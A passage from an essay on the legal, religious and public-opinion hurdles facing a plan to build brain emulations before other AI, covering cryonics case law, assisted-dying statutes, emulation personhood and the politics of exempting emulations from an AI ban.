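The closest real case concerned cryonics. Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician with a brain tumour, asked the California courts to let him be preserved before the tumour destroyed his memories and personality. In *Donaldson v. Van de Kamp* (1992), the Court of Appeal refused. It accepted that he could end his own life but found no constitutional right to another person's help, and left any change in the law to the legislature.

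Assisted-dying laws have since opened a partial route. Oregon's law lets an adult with less than six months to live take a lethal drug herself, but expressly does not authorise lethal injection. A preservation team could wait nearby but could not begin until she was dead. In Canada and the Netherlands a clinician may inject the drug, so the team would know almost to the minute when to begin. Dutch hospitals already use this arrangement for organ donation after euthanasia, and it would meet the standard that brain-preservation practitioners call ideal.

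For an eligible patient, then, a good scan may need less legal change than its supporters assume. Starting preservation before death would need more. Canada's Criminal Code allows a clinician to administer "a substance" that causes death, and that wording covers a chemical fixative, but clinicians must also follow professional standards, which were not written for embalming living patients. A healthy forty-year-old researcher would not qualify under any of these laws. To let her volunteer, legislators would have to permit a killing for the benefit of a research programme, which is a far bigger step than relieving a dying patient's suffering. American doctors' support for preservation drops sharply when it would begin before the heart stops.

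### Legal and religious personhood

An emulated woman would be legally dead. Her estate would have passed to her heirs, and nothing in existing law would make the emulation a person, even if it had her memories. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. Unless a court decided that she was not AI, an emulated woman in Utah could not own property or sue the company that ran her.

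Operators might find it convenient if the law treated emulations as software, since no court could then order them to release an emulated worker. But that legal status would also confirm the fears of abuse and ownership that were common in the Nottingham survey. A programme seeking public permission may therefore have to ask for legal protections for emulations that make its plan harder to carry out.

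Some religious bodies have taken positions on machine personhood, mostly with ordinary AI in mind. *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, published in 2019 by the Southern Baptist Convention's public policy arm, says people should not assign human identity, worth, dignity or moral agency to technology. The Vatican's 2025 note *Antiqua et Nova* treats human intelligence as belonging to a person who is both body and soul, and warns against equating it with what a machine does. On either view, an emulation would probably be an object rather than the surviving person. That gives religious bodies a reason to deny it rights and to tell believers they wouldn't survive through a scan, but not obviously a reason to forbid others from making one.

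The Dalai Lama has been more open. In *Gentle Bridges* (1992), a record of his conversations with scientists, he was asked about this and did not rule out that a stream of consciousness could enter a computer if the machine provided a suitable physical basis. His spoken answer is not official Buddhist doctrine.

### Asking for a ban and an exception

Supporters of an emulation-first plan need the public to be worried enough to restrict other AI but not so worried that it restricts emulation too. The AIMS figures suggest that enough worry to restrict other AI is achievable, but that the same respondents would include brain copies in the ban.

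Supporters can reply that voters would distinguish emulation from AI if it were presented as something human or medical. Some evidence supports this. People show more moral concern for digital copies of human brains than for other AI, and they are far more willing to accept brain implants as treatment than as enhancement. The restriction movement's rhetoric also leaves room for the distinction, since a fear of nonhuman minds does not obviously extend to an emulation of a dead relative.

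Cloning is a serious difficulty for this reply. Most Americans wanted it banned, even though a cloned child would be as human as any other and supporters could describe cloning as a treatment for infertility. The public evidently doesn't always make an exception for a technology that creates human beings and has a medical purpose.

The exception that voters would accept most readily might be useless for AI safety. Suppose that Congress exempted emulations of dying patients, limited to one copy each and no more than human speed. Ten volunteers would supply at most ten person-years of work a year, whereas fast copies of them could supply millions. A wider exemption would restore the research programme, but it would permit the copying and faster speeds that make an emulation resemble the AI that voters wanted to ban.

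A survey could test how much the medical description affects support for a ban. Researchers could describe the same emulation to some respondents as a kind of AI and to others as a way of saving a dying woman, ask both groups whether to ban it, and then ask again after revealing that the woman's employer planned to copy her. No known published study has done this.

Timing would also matter. Supporters who ask for an exemption while a bill is being drafted would have to persuade legislators with more urgent concerns to protect a technology that doesn't exist, while waiting until the bill passes would mean persuading a majority to loosen a safety law. Sanders and Casar also want international agreements against superintelligence, and any exemption would then need other governments' consent. Those governments would have to believe that a guarded building full of fast computers was running only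 the emulations of ten exempt volunteers.
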